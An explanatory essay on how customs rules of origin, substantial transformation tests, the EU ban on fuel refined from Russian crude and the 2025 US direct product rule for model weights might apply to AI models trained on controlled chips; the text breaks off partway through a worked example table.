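# Rules of origin and substantial transformation tests applied to AI models

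## What rules of origin do, and what a tainted AI model would be

Rules of origin are the laws and procedures that determine which country a product comes from. Customs authorities use them to charge the right tariff, enforce trade restrictions, and decide whether a shipment qualifies for a trade preference. They matter to AI policy because governments now restrict the chips used to train AI models, which raises the old customs problem of how to treat a finished product made with a restricted input. No government applies a full rule of origin to AI models, so anyone writing one would have to start from the law on ordinary goods.

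### Why customs needs an origin

The duty on a crate of bicycles may depend on where they came from, so a customs officer cannot work it out from the bicycles alone. In the United States, the importer declares the country of origin, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks the declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules of Origin* (2026), a wrong declaration can lead to delay, detention or refusal of the goods, and fraud can lead to fines or a criminal investigation.

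Rules of origin are either non-preferential or preferential. Non-preferential rules apply to imports from any country that receives the importing state's standard tariff treatment. Preferential rules determine which goods qualify for better treatment, usually a reduced or zero duty under a free trade agreement. Without these rules, a non-member could send its goods through a member's port to get the lower rate.

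Origin is easy to determine for a product "wholly obtained" in one country, such as wheat grown and harvested there. Most manufactured goods combine parts from several places. Under non-preferential rules, their origin is generally the country where they last underwent substantial transformation, which is processing that turns inputs into a new article with a different name, character or use. No general US statute sets out how to determine where that happened. Outside textiles and clothing, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) generally decides case by case, using regulations, earlier rulings and court decisions. In 2008 CBP proposed rules to standardize the method but never adopted them because businesses and others objected to the likely compliance costs.

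Free trade agreements tend to be more exact, and set one of three tests product by product:

- A change of tariff heading: the finished product must fall under a different customs classification from its foreign inputs.
- A content share: a minimum percentage of the product's value must come from the member countries, as with the 75% that the US-Mexico-Canada agreement requires for cars.
- A named process: a particular operation, for instance a specified chemical reaction, must happen in the member countries.

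Many agreements also allow cumulation, which means counting work done in any member country as if it were done in one.

The 1994 Agreement on Rules of Origin requires World Trade Organization (WTO) members to apply their non-preferential rules consistently, openly and without discrimination. Members must also give origin assessments on request and may not change their rules retroactively, according to the World Customs Organization's *Agreement on Rules of Origin*. Under Article 3 of the agreement, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a good's origin would be the country where it was wholly obtained or, if several countries were involved in producing it, the country of the last substantial transformation. That article takes effect only once members have harmonized their rules. They gave themselves three years, according to METI, Japan's trade ministry, but the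 Congressional Research Service still described the work as ongoing in April 2026. In the meantime, two countries can lawfully assign different origins to the same product. A treaty that referred simply to "the origin" of an AI model would leave room for the same disagreement.

### How a model is made

A developer starts with data, such as large collections of text and images, and code that sets the model's structure and training procedure. The model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, chips repeatedly run the data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first large training run, called pre-training, produces a base model. Developers then do post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better outputs. Each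 round produces a new set of weights. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can copy it and train the model further somewhere else.

These stages already appear in draft treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters (roughly, its weights), from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Post-training is any run after pre-training, but it also includes all training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect, so the legal stage can depend on when the model was created as well as on what the engineers did.

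Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, took about 3×10^24 operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second when running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years. Frontier developers therefore need thousands of chips. Governments find chips the easiest part of the process to control because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas data and code are far easier to copy.

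An AI chip is controlled if an export control or an agreement between states restricts its sale, possession or use. The term describes a chip's legal status more than its hardware. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, chip sales to member states have a presumption of approval, while sales of the same chips to non-members have a presumption of denial. A tainted model is one that a rule restricts because its developer trained it on controlled chips.

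### Origin and taint are different questions

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A trains a base model on 10,000 controlled chips. A company in country B buys the weights, post-trains them on chips that it holds lawfully, and sells the result to customers in country C. Customs officials in C applying a rule of origin would have to name one country. They would choose B if they thought the post-training was substantial enough to make a new product, and A otherwise. Officials applying a taint rule would check whether controlled chips helped to produce the model, and would find that they did, regardless of where the work was finished.

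If the company in A had used only unrestricted chips, the model would have the same origin but no taint. A ban on models originating in A would therefore block the clean model if officials assigned it to A, and allow the tainted one if they assigned it to B. A version of the second problem occurs in ordinary trade, where manufacturers facing a high US tariff sometimes do light processing in a second country and declare the goods as coming from there.

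Origin law also ignores the origin of the machines, tools and energy used in production, which it calls "neutral elements". A shirt sewn in Vietnam on German machines does not become German. On that view, an AI chip is like a sewing machine, because it is used to make the weights but no part of it ends up in them. A taint rule has to reverse this principle and take the chip into account. Precedents for doing so include the Montreal Protocol's clause on products made with ozone-depleting substances and a US export-control rule on model weights.

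Origin tests are still useful because a taint rule has to settle some of the same questions. Whoever writes the rule must decide how much controlled computing is enough to taint a model, and whether later training can turn a tainted model into a new, untainted one. Content shares were designed for the first kind of question, and substantial transformation for the second.

### Why states might want a taint rule

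An agreement that limits AI chips binds only the states that join it. An outsider may still have chips that it bought before the controls, smuggled in or made itself. If it can train a model on them and sell that model to customers inside the agreement, the members' own developers face a restriction that their competitors don't, and the sales help pay for the outsider's next training run. If members close their market to such models, the outsider has less to gain from training them.

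*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known proposal along these lines. It would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual models, for meeting minimum standards of AI regulation. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialized chips and other AI inputs there. The paper suggests making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an international agreement usually takes political effort, which each state would prefer to leave to others. Under this proposal, the restrictions would already be in domestic law, so states would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them.

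This is closer to a taint rule than to a rule of origin, since one uncertified link anywhere in the supply chain is enough to exclude the product. But the taint depends on the country and its regulator, so a model trained on smuggled chips in a certified country would pass, at least until the country lost its certificate, while a harmless model from an uncertified country would not. The proposal is also vague about what the ban would cover. The report refers to supply chains that "embody" AI, while GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the same plan, refers to goods that "integrate" AI systems. A car whose voice controls run on a foreign model falls under either word, but a car whose engineers used a foreign model to design the brakes might fall under "embody" and probably not "integrate".

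Trager and colleagues base their confidence on other industries. They point out that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passengers, under a system in which the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short of international safety standards. Better aircraft must explain a good deal of that decline. Aircraft are also easier to police because they have to land where authorities can see them. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would need to evolve to cope with it.

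They argue that such import bans are, at first sight, compatible with WTO law because of its exceptions for safety and essential security interests. Their appendix gives two cautions that bear directly on taint. The exceptions usually concern the final product and only "arguably" cover how it was made, and it is debatable whether international trade law covers AI at all.

Later draft treaties have not clearly adopted the import ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, cites the 2023 report. The draft by Scher and colleagues has many trade measures, but most limit what non-members can get from members. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from non-members, and the commentary suggests that they could also stop non-members from renting chips through the cloud or using members' models online. The draft also includes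 trade restrictions as a step to try before "protective actions", which extend to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Yet the articles on training, chip holdings, chip production, chip use, disputes and protective actions contain no specific rule against importing a model.

One reason may be that a coalition prepared to destroy a data centre has less need to boycott the models trained there. Another is that Scher and colleagues, who count between 50 and 100 existing models above their proposed limit of 10^24 operations, consider it infeasible to stop people from using those whose weights are already public. They would instead cap further training of such models at 10^23 operations. Any taint rule that covered weights already in circulation would face the same difficulty.

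### How a model crosses a border

A model can reach a foreign customer in three ways. The seller can send the weights as a file, normally over the internet. The seller can keep the weights on its own servers and give the customer hosted access, so that only questions and answers cross the border. Or the model can arrive inside another product, such as a robot or a car. Customs officers reliably see only the third kind of delivery, and they see it as a robot or a car, whose classification and origin depend on its parts and assembly. A file sent online does not pass a customs post. Hosted access looks more like a service than a good, and customs duties do not ordinarily apply to services.

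In 1998 WTO members also declared that they would continue "not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", a commitment known as the e-commerce moratorium, and they renewed it every few years. According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), the United States sought an extension to the end of 2030 at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, while Brazil and Türkiye insisted on a two-year extension. Members did not reach consensus, and the moratorium expired. The USTR blamed the two countries for blocking a deal that 164 members had accepted, in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

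Even while the moratorium lasted, members never agreed on what it covered. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) includes software without qualification. Jose describes three competing readings, and they would have treated a model quite differently:

| Reading of the moratorium | What it protected from duties | Applied to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Only the transmission, the "bits and bytes" | A state could charge duty on the value of the weights |
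| Intermediate | Digital versions of former physical goods, software included | Weights sold as software probably exempt; hosted access outside the moratorium |
| Broad | The transmission and everything in it | Weights and hosted access both exempt |

Whether an electronic transmission is a good or a service is also unsettled. WTO members put rules of origin for electronic commerce on a work programme in 1998. Only Indonesia is known to have created a tariff line for software and other digital goods sent electronically. It set the duty at zero and has since promised the United States that it would abolish the line.

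The expiry has not produced a wave of new duties. Jose reports that 67 members are bringing a separate e-commerce agreement into force among themselves, with a permanent ban on such duties, and that 23 had made a similar pledge to one another by May 2026. The 67 have not managed to bring their agreement into the WTO's legal framework. According to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026), the United States disputes even the WTO Director-General's authority to act as the agreement's depositary, while the European Union defends that authority. A depositary is the official who keeps a treaty's papers.

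All of these commitments concern duties, so neither the moratorium nor its end affects whether a government may ban tainted models. But governments lack a system for declaring incoming files, valuing them and stating their origin, because they had little reason to build one during the long duty-free period. Jose counts rules of origin among the practical obstacles for any country that now wants to tax electronic imports. The African Continental Free Trade Area has gone furthest. Its Digital Trade Protocol provides duty-free treatment for digital products that originate in a member state, with the criteria set out in an annex on rules of origin. That annex deals with origin, however, and a government that wanted to keep out tainted weights would still need a way to learn which chips were used to train them.

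## The substantial transformation test applied to training and fine-tuning

A government that applied ordinary origin rules to an AI model would have to decide which stage of training was the model's last substantial transformation. Under the US test, a product is substantially transformed when it gains a new name, character or use. Judges developed this test in disputes over physical goods. Customs officials have since extended it to downloaded software, the closest they have come to ruling on an AI model.

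### The test in the courts

The wording of the substantial transformation test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Ass'n v. United States* (1908). The brewer had imported corks from Spain, used them to bottle beer for export, and claimed $27,000 in "drawback", a refund of duty on imported materials that a manufacturer turns into something else and exports. According to the Court, workers sorted, branded, cleaned and steamed the corks, bathed them in glycerin and alcohol, and dried them. This took up to three days, and without it the beer would have gone flat and tasted of cork. The Court refused the refund because the treated corks were still corks. It held that a change was not enough unless "a new and different article" emerged with "a distinctive name, character or use".

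In *Data General Corp v. United States* (1982), the Court of International Trade, which hears US customs disputes, applied the test to programmable read-only memory chips, or PROMs. A PROM leaves the factory able to store information but containing none. Data General's engineers wrote a pattern into each chip by breaking or joining tiny connections inside it, a change that was practically irreversible. The government argued that this was a quick finishing step compared with the roughly 320 hours spent fabricating the circuit. The court agreed that copying a pattern from a master chip was quick, but noted that experienced engineers had needed much time to develop the pattern and the master. It held that programming gave the chip its "essence", the stored memory, and made it a US product.

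The court was stricter in *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016). Energizer's workers in Vermont took about seven minutes to assemble a military flashlight from around 50 parts, nearly all of them Chinese. Energizer argued that US production accounted for 45% of the $23.55 cost, but the court gave that little weight. It found no change in character, because no part changed shape or composition, and no change in use, because every part had a "pre-determined end-use" in the flashlight when it arrived. The court also noted that the flashlight could be taken apart again, unlike a sewn pillowcase, which can't be turned back into a bolt of cloth.

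In principle, a change in any one of name, character or use is enough, but judges give the name the least weight. The customs lawyer John Peterson, in *Substantial Transformation*, finds no recent decision that rests on a change of name alone. He also describes results that are hard to reconcile. Putting filler sheets into a binder made a new product, a photo album, but drawing rigid steel rod into flexible wire did not. The role of predetermined use is also disputed. In *Cyber Power* (2022), the Court of International Trade rejected the argument that parts with a predetermined use can never undergo substantial transformation. Under that rule, almost nothing would pass the test, since almost every part has a predetermined use.

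Training usually works on a single set of weights, so cases about treating one material are a better guide to it than cases about assembly. The U.S. Court of International Trade discussed two such cases in *Energizer*. In the first, galvanizing steel sheet in New Zealand gave it a new origin, because the process made a strong, brittle product formable and resistant to rust. The original and galvanized steel competed in perhaps 1% or 2% of uses. In the second, heat-treating parts for hand tools did not change their origin. The treatment altered the metal's microstructure, but the parts kept their form and intended use.

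In the European Union, Article 60 of the Union Customs Code assigns goods to the country of their "last, substantial, economically-justified processing or working". A business equipped for the purpose must do the work, which must either produce a new product or represent "an important stage of manufacture". Peterson considers such tests fundamentally the same as the American one, but two of the differences would matter for AI. First, a developer could argue that a long post-training run was an important stage even if it did not result in a new product. Second, the US test has no phrase equivalent to "economically-justified". Under the EU's detailed rules, processing does not meet that requirement if its purpose was to avoid a trade measure, so officials could disregard a training run that a company did abroad only to escape a ban.

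### How US customs treats software

For larger purchases, US government agencies can generally buy only products of the United States or of "designated countries", most of which have a procurement or trade agreement with the United States. China and India are not designated, so software companies with programmers there ask US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) where their products originate.

CBP issued its first ruling on software supplied only by download in June 2012. The Government Contractor's *Country Of Origin Requirements For Intangible Software* (2014) describes the ruling, H192146, which concerned Talend's database software. Talend designed the software in France, had the source code written in China, did the "software build" in France, and tested the result in China. During the build, a compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into object code that a computer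 can run. The build accounted for only about 20% of the work, but CBP named France as the country of origin because the primary design and the build took place there.

Later rulings depend more clearly on the build. They include U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Software Products* (2019), on products that incorporated modified open-source code, and two 2025 rulings, *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* and *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server*.

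| Ruling | Software | Source code written in | Compiled in | Last substantial transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H192146 (2012) | Talend database software | China | France | France |
| H243606 (2013) | AvePoint DocAve | US and China | US | US |
| H268858 (2016) | Four products | Malaysia | US | US |
| H301776 (2019) | CIS Secure Computing products | US and Canada | US | US |
| H342822 (2025) | Unifyia identity software | 80% India, 20% US | US | US |
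| H349776 (2025) | AvePoint FLY Server | 80% China, 20% US (by hours) | US | US |

AvePoint gave U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a breakdown of the hours spent developing FLY Server, a program for moving files into Microsoft's systems. Writing source code took 25% of all development time, and four-fifths of that work was done in China. The software build took 15%, all in the United States. CBP found that the build changed the product's name from source code to object code, its character from computer code to finished software, and its use from instructions to an executable program. CBP did not rely on the total hours, though it might have reached the same result that way, since 68% of them were worked in the United States.

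In the Unifyia case, the US team cleaned up and debugged the code, then sent it through a US-based platform or server that compiled it automatically. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) found that the substantial transformation occurred at that automatic step. If Unifyia had used a server in India, the same reasoning would seem to make India the software's country of origin, even if the engineers who started the build were in Washington. CBP did not have to decide that, because the team and the server were in the same country.

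These rulings are an odd basis for a rule about AI. CBP relied on *Data General* in the early ones, but The Government Contractor pointed out that the Talend ruling never explained how a case about memory chips applied to a download, or why the build was decisive. A build is also easy to move, so a company can change its program's origin by compiling the code in another country while its programmers stay where they are.

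CBP has been less willing to find substantial transformation when a company loads finished software onto a device. Crowell & Moring's *CBP Says Again More Than Software Download Needed* reports that CBP distinguishes "download" from "programming", and found that loading a laptop's operating system and basic start-up software did not change the laptop's origin. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Origin of Tablet Computers Is Subject of CBP Ruling* reports that installing US-developed firmware did not transform a tablet either, because the imported tablet already had what it needed to accept the firmware. CBP ruled more favorably on an ultrasound machine in 2026, finding that it could produce diagnostic images only after workers in the United States had assembled and programmed it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Ultrasound System*.

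U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) does not appear to have ruled on software that contains a trained model, though in 2026 it took up the origin of a rack-sized AI server with 72 graphics processors. To rule on a model, CBP would have to decide whether training is like a software build. If it is, the model would originate where the training run took place. Training and building are both automated processes that turn material people have prepared into something a computer can use. But a compiler translates instructions that programmers have already written, while training produces most of what makes the model valuable.

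CBP could instead apply the build rule to the finished application. For example, if a company in country B downloaded weights from country A, wrote a small chat program around them, and compiled the program in B, it could argue that the build made a single new product originating in B. The better view is that the build leaves the weights unchanged, much like an operating system copied onto a laptop. If CBP accepted the company's argument, companies could give almost any model a new origin with a few hours of work.

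### Six ways to change a model

In each hypothetical case below, a developer in country B changes a file from country A and offers the result for sale. If the change is a substantial transformation, the result is a product of B.

**A first training run from random weights.** Country B, where the training takes place, is the likely origin. The file from country A contains only random numbers, so the untrained model produces gibberish. Training turns it into a base model with a trade name, patterns learned from the data, and many possible uses. This is close to *Data General*, where engineers turned a blank PROM into a working memory. The objections are weak. They are that the weights keep the same structure, that the developer always meant to train them, and that developers can retrain a model, whereas nobody could reprogram a PROM. But random weights have no real market, and, as *Cyber Power*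 shows, almost no process would count as a substantial transformation if an intended use were enough to rule one out.

In **continued pretraining**, a developer trains a base model further on a large body of new data, such as medical text or a language the model handles poorly. The result usually gets a new name, but sellers can rename a product at will. On character, one side would cite the galvanized steel and argue that the model has gained abilities it lacked. The other would cite the heat-treated tools and argue that changing the numbers inside a language model still leaves a language model. Use is the best guide, because officials can check whether customers treat the two models as substitutes. If hospitals would buy the new model and had no use for the old one, B has a good case. If the new model is only somewhat better at everything, B's case is weaker, because the model resembles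 Anheuser-Busch's corks.

A hypothetical run using 30% as much computing as the first would be weak evidence of substantial transformation by itself. Courts sometimes consider the extent of the work or the value it adds, but only as supporting factors, and they disagree about whether to consider value at all. One objection to considering value is that two importers could do identical work but charge different prices, and their goods could then be assigned different origins.

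**Reinforcement learning.** A base model continues whatever text it receives. Reinforcement learning, usually after some fine-tuning on examples, can turn it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that writes and tests software. A developer in B could call that a new use and a new character, since Peterson cites a definition of character that includes function. Courts have also given weight to whether processing converts a "producer's good", which only a manufacturer can use, into a "consumer good". In one case, an importer machined and heat-treated steel forgings into pipe fittings ready for sale. Turning a base model into a chatbot fits this pattern fairly well.

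However, the company in A may have built the base model specifically for others to post-train. In an older case that the court relied on in *Energizer*, a company made shoe uppers in Indonesia and sold them to a US shoemaker, which attached the soles. This was not a substantial transformation, because the shoemaker had only completed the process that the maker of the uppers intended. An opponent could also argue that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had. Researchers disagree about how far that is true, and a customs officer cannot settle it. On balance, the change in use probably favours B if A supplied a raw base model, but this is much harder to argue if A supplied a working assistant and B made it better at mathematics. South Korea has avoided the problem in its national model programme by using a "from scratch" test based on the first training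 run.

**Light fine-tuning.** A developer can train a finished model on a few thousand examples to give it a house style or teach it a company's forms. Often the only output is an "adapter", a small file of adjustments that users can attach to the original weights or remove. The tablet ruling supports A as the origin, since the model already had everything it needed to accept the changes. CBP's own decision on the Energizer flashlight also supports A. CBP described the flashlight's programming as "only an enhancement" that left its fundamental nature alone, as Page recounts in *Determining Origin in a Predetermined World*. A removable adapter also resembles a flashlight that can be taken apart.

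B's best argument is that a small amount of training can greatly change how a model is used. A brief run can turn a general model into a narrow tool for screening X-rays, or remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. *Data General* supports counting the skill behind a short operation as well as its length. Most light fine-tuning would still leave the origin in A, but some wouldn't, and the amount of compute would not reliably distinguish the two. The European Commission does use compute as the measure in a different context, treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its legal provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute.

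**Quantization** stores each weight at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the file by about three-quarters, so a model that needed a server may run on a laptop. The model's name typically gains a suffix. B could point out that the process rewrites almost every number, permanently discards detail, and makes the model usable on new devices. B might also compare it to compiling source code into a form that a particular machine can run. But the original model could already run, unlike uncompiled source code, and the quantized version performs the same tasks, usually a little less accurately. According to Peterson, orange juice reconstituted from concentrate was not a new product in a 1986 case. A quantized model seems no more transformed, so its origin should remain A.

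**Merging.** Developers can combine models that share a structure by averaging their weights, sometimes giving one model more influence. This is the closest of the six to assembly. B could say that the originals lose their separate names and that nobody can recover them from the merged file. The result may also combine skills, such as coding and Japanese, that no single original had. This fits the appeals court's question in the pillowcase case, whether the parts "lose their identity" in a new article. A would reply that merging can take minutes on an ordinary computer and involves no training. In a 1992 ruling that Page discusses, CBP treated assembling golf clubs from finished heads and shafts as simple assembly, and the original models were finished products too. The analogy is imperfect because a club's head and shaft remain visible, but judges who followed *Energizer* closely would probably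 reject B's claim.

If merging counted as substantial transformation, the rule would have a serious loophole, because a developer could average a model from country A with a nearly identical copy and claim a new product. EU officials could dismiss that as processing with no economic justification if they could show why the developer did it. US officials would have to argue that the name, character and use were all unchanged.

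### The chips would not count

The answers above do not depend on which chips the developer used, where those chips were made or whether they were smuggled, because officials would compare the weights before and after training. The place where the chips operate may help determine the model's origin, as the server's location did in the Unifyia ruling.

Trade rules elsewhere make this explicit. Under the EU's 2015 delegated customs regulation, officials disregard the origin of energy and fuel, plant and equipment, machines and tools, and any materials that do not enter the final goods. The US-Mexico-Canada agreement (USMCA) reaches a similar result by treating "indirect materials" as originating in the member countries wherever they were made. These are materials, such as fuel, tools and catalysts, that manufacturers use in production without physically incorporating them in the product.

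The EU text would exclude the controlled chip from the origin calculation. If a training chip were an indirect material under the USMCA text, it would count as local, which could only help the model qualify. Treating computing as a consumable input would not change either result, because both texts also cover fuel, which is also consumed.

Ignoring the origin of machines and tools makes sense for most goods. A sewing machine may produce thousands of shirts, and tracing its origin through each one would take a lot of work for little benefit. The case is weaker for a frontier model, where chips are among the largest costs and one training run can occupy thousands of them for months. But officials could not reinterpret "machines and tools" to exclude chips. A taint rule would have to count chips explicitly, as export-control lawyers have done for other equipment with direct product rules.

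### Refining and the lost origin of crude oil

Counting the chips as an input would leave a second problem, which is that an input's previous origin disappears from the legal description of the product once the input has undergone substantial transformation. This rule suits a consumer who wants to know where a toothbrush was made, but it works poorly for a government trying to keep out the input.

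Russian oil is a recent example. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments restricted Russian crude and capped the price at which their companies could help ship it, but refineries elsewhere kept buying it. Under guidance from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, Russian oil that undergoes substantial transformation in another country is no longer of Russian origin, and the price cap stops applying. Distillation, the basic step in refining, is enough, so diesel made in India from Russian crude counted as Indian.

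OPIS's *EU Ban on Fuel Made From Russian Crude Kicks in* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the EU and the United Kingdom imported about 290,000 barrels a day of fuel made from Russian crude in 2025. Indian refineries processed 80% of that and Turkish refineries 15%. The EU decided to ban these imports in its 18th package of sanctions, which S&P Global (2025) describes as a major change of policy.

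The ban, Article 3ma of the EU's main sanctions regulation on Russia, took effect on 21 January 2026. According to Hill Dickinson's *EU prohibits import of refined petroleum products* (2026), it applies to petroleum products "obtained in a third country" from Russian crude. Tullverket, the Swedish customs agency, describes the products in *Documentation requirements for petroleum products* as "containing" Russian crude, which is simpler but less exact, because refining has turned the crude into something else. "Obtained from" would also be the better phrase for AI, since a model contains no part of the chips that trained it. The diesel remains Indian for other customs purposes, but the EU has added a separate test of which crude the refinery used.

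Importers have to answer that question with documents. In *Import Ban on Refined Products Obtained from Russian Crude Oil* (2026), its guidance on the ban, the European Commission expects them to show where the crude was extracted and advises them to get a contractual guarantee from the supplier. They should take extra care with shipments from Türkiye, India and China. There are two shortcuts:

- Importers need no evidence about the crude for products from eight partner countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Japan.
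- If a country exported more crude than it imported in the previous year, officials presume that its refineries used domestic crude. The importer need only prove the origin of the fuel itself, unless the authorities have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The second shortcut again uses the fuel's origin under the ordinary rule, but only as evidence. That origin can determine how much the importer has to prove, though it no longer settles whether the ban applies.

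Refineries that handle both Russian and other crude are harder to deal with because mixed oil cannot be separated. They can sell to the EU if they process Russian crude on a separate line and can prove it. Otherwise, they must show that the production line received and processed no Russian crude in the 60 days before the cargo's bill of lading, the shipping document. The Commission rejects "mass balancing", in which a refinery mixes its crude and assigns the Russian share to domestic customers on paper. Even if the calculation were accurate, EU buyers would still be supporting a business that pays Russia for oil. Small residues that cannot be pumped out of a tank are exempt.

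In June 2026 the Commission added a numerical check for refineries with separate lines. In its example, a refinery has one line that can process 400,000 barrels a day for domestic and other non-EU customers, and another that can process 800,000 barrels a day for export to the EU. Over 60 days, the first line can process at most 24 million barrels. If the refinery received more Russian crude than that, some must have gone into the export line, and its fuel is ineligible until a new 60-day period falls within the limit. Even if the refinery passes the check, the importer also needs independent evidence that valves, pipes and control systems keep the two lines apart.

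An AI developer with both controlled and unrestricted chips could try to make the same kind of case, claiming that it trained its domestic model on the controlled chips and its export model on the unrestricted ones. Officials could ask for proof that the two clusters were separate, and compare the computing used for the domestic model with the capacity of the controlled chips. They would also have to check that no model weights moved between the clusters, since copying a file is much easier than rerouting crude oil through a sealed pipe.

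The 60-day rule would not carry over to base models. A refinery that stops buying Russian crude eventually uses up or ships out what it has. But if a developer trained a base model on controlled chips three years ago, every later version starts from the results of that run, even if the developer has since scrapped the chips.

The oil ban is also limited to products in tariff heading 2710, which includes petrol, diesel and jet fuel. The Commission's guidance confirms that products in a neighbouring heading, 2707, are outside the ban even when a refinery makes them from Russian crude. A rule for AI models would need a similar limit. Without one, it could extend from a base model to its fine-tuned versions, then to the applications that run on them, and eventually to the goods that people design with those applications.

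## The direct product rule for model weights

US export-control law already takes production equipment into account. Under a direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under US law if its maker used US technology or a plant built with it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of civilian items with military uses, wrote such a rule for AI model weights. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. The rule is still probably the most developed legal text that ties a model's status to the chips that trained it.

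### How a direct product rule works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply only to items "subject to" them. These include items in the United States, US-made items anywhere, and foreign-made items with more than a small percentage of controlled US content. They also include certain items made abroad by a plant, or by any "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software.

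BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) distinguishes several direct product rules by the US technology involved, the plant, the product and the destination. The national security rule, for instance, covers only products that BIS already controls for national security reasons and that are going to certain countries.

The direct product rule is the reverse of the "neutral elements" principle. If BIS wrote such a rule for shirts, a shirt sewn in Vietnam could need a US licence because of the sewing machine used to make it.

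Bosch, the German engineering company, incurred a penalty of about $36 million under the direct product rule in June 2026. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software using chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of US technology. BIS treated that equipment as major components of the German plants. Since Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, it needed US licences for products made in Germany. The case is a useful precedent for AI because one of the products was software, which contains no part of the equipment used to make it.

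Substantial transformation is no defence against these controls. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, and its Korean affiliate agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports. They had moved the assembly and testing of partly US-made equipment to South Korea, and their compliance staff had concluded that the work there made the equipment foreign. BIS said the staff had "incorrectly" applied a substantial transformation test. Miller & Chevalier point out that the EAR contains no such test. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the maximum the law allows.

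### The January 2025 rule

BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the US control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and curating data did not.

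BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. An exporter needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, or to transfer them to someone else within a foreign country. BIS would presume approval for the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and denial for everywhere else.

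Weights trained in the United States were subject to the EAR anyway. To reach weights trained abroad, BIS added a direct product rule at 15 CFR 734.9(l). AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text, which has three conditions:

- **Item.** The foreign-made weights must fall under ECCN 4E091.
- **Plant.** A plant outside the United States, or a major component of one, must have produced the weights. That plant or component must itself be subject to the EAR and fall under one of nine listed classifications, which cover advanced chips and the servers and other equipment that contain them.
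- **Destination.** The weights must be going to "any location worldwide", so this condition excludes nothing.

Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States, so the second condition depends on another direct product rule, 734.9(h). Under that rule, a chip made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR if, for example, its designers used certain US software or the factory used certain US-derived tools. The January 2025 rule extended 734.9(h) to chips going anywhere in the world, so US jurisdiction over the technology also covered the chips and, through them, the weights.

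The rule applied whether or not the developer had obtained the chips legally, so a company with a US licence for every chip was covered in the same way as one that had smuggled them. A treaty drafter would have to decide whether to copy this. The rule is too broad for a treaty meant to punish smuggling, but the legality of the purchase is irrelevant if the aim is to control every powerful model that depends on a coalition's technology.

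A note to the rule kept later versions of a model within its scope, including any "further trained or modified via post-training techniques" such as fine-tuning and quantization. BIS explained in the preamble that a model would stay in scope even if the further training was done on unlisted equipment. Under ordinary origin rules, by contrast, a long reinforcement learning run in another country might give a model a new origin.

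### A foreign model, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian company trains a model in São Paulo on 20,000 legally purchased Nvidia H100 chips. The run takes about four months and uses 2×10^26 operations. The company keeps the weights private and wants to sell a copy to a Chilean bank while the January 2025 rule is in force.

| Step | Hypothetical Brazilian model | Result |
|---|---|---|
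| Are the weights published? | No | Continue |
| Did training take 10^26 operations or more? | Yes, 2×10^26 | Continue |
| Is a published model at least as capable? | No | The weights fall under ECCN 4E091 |
| Did listed equipment outside the US produce them? | Yes, H100s in São Paulo | Continue |
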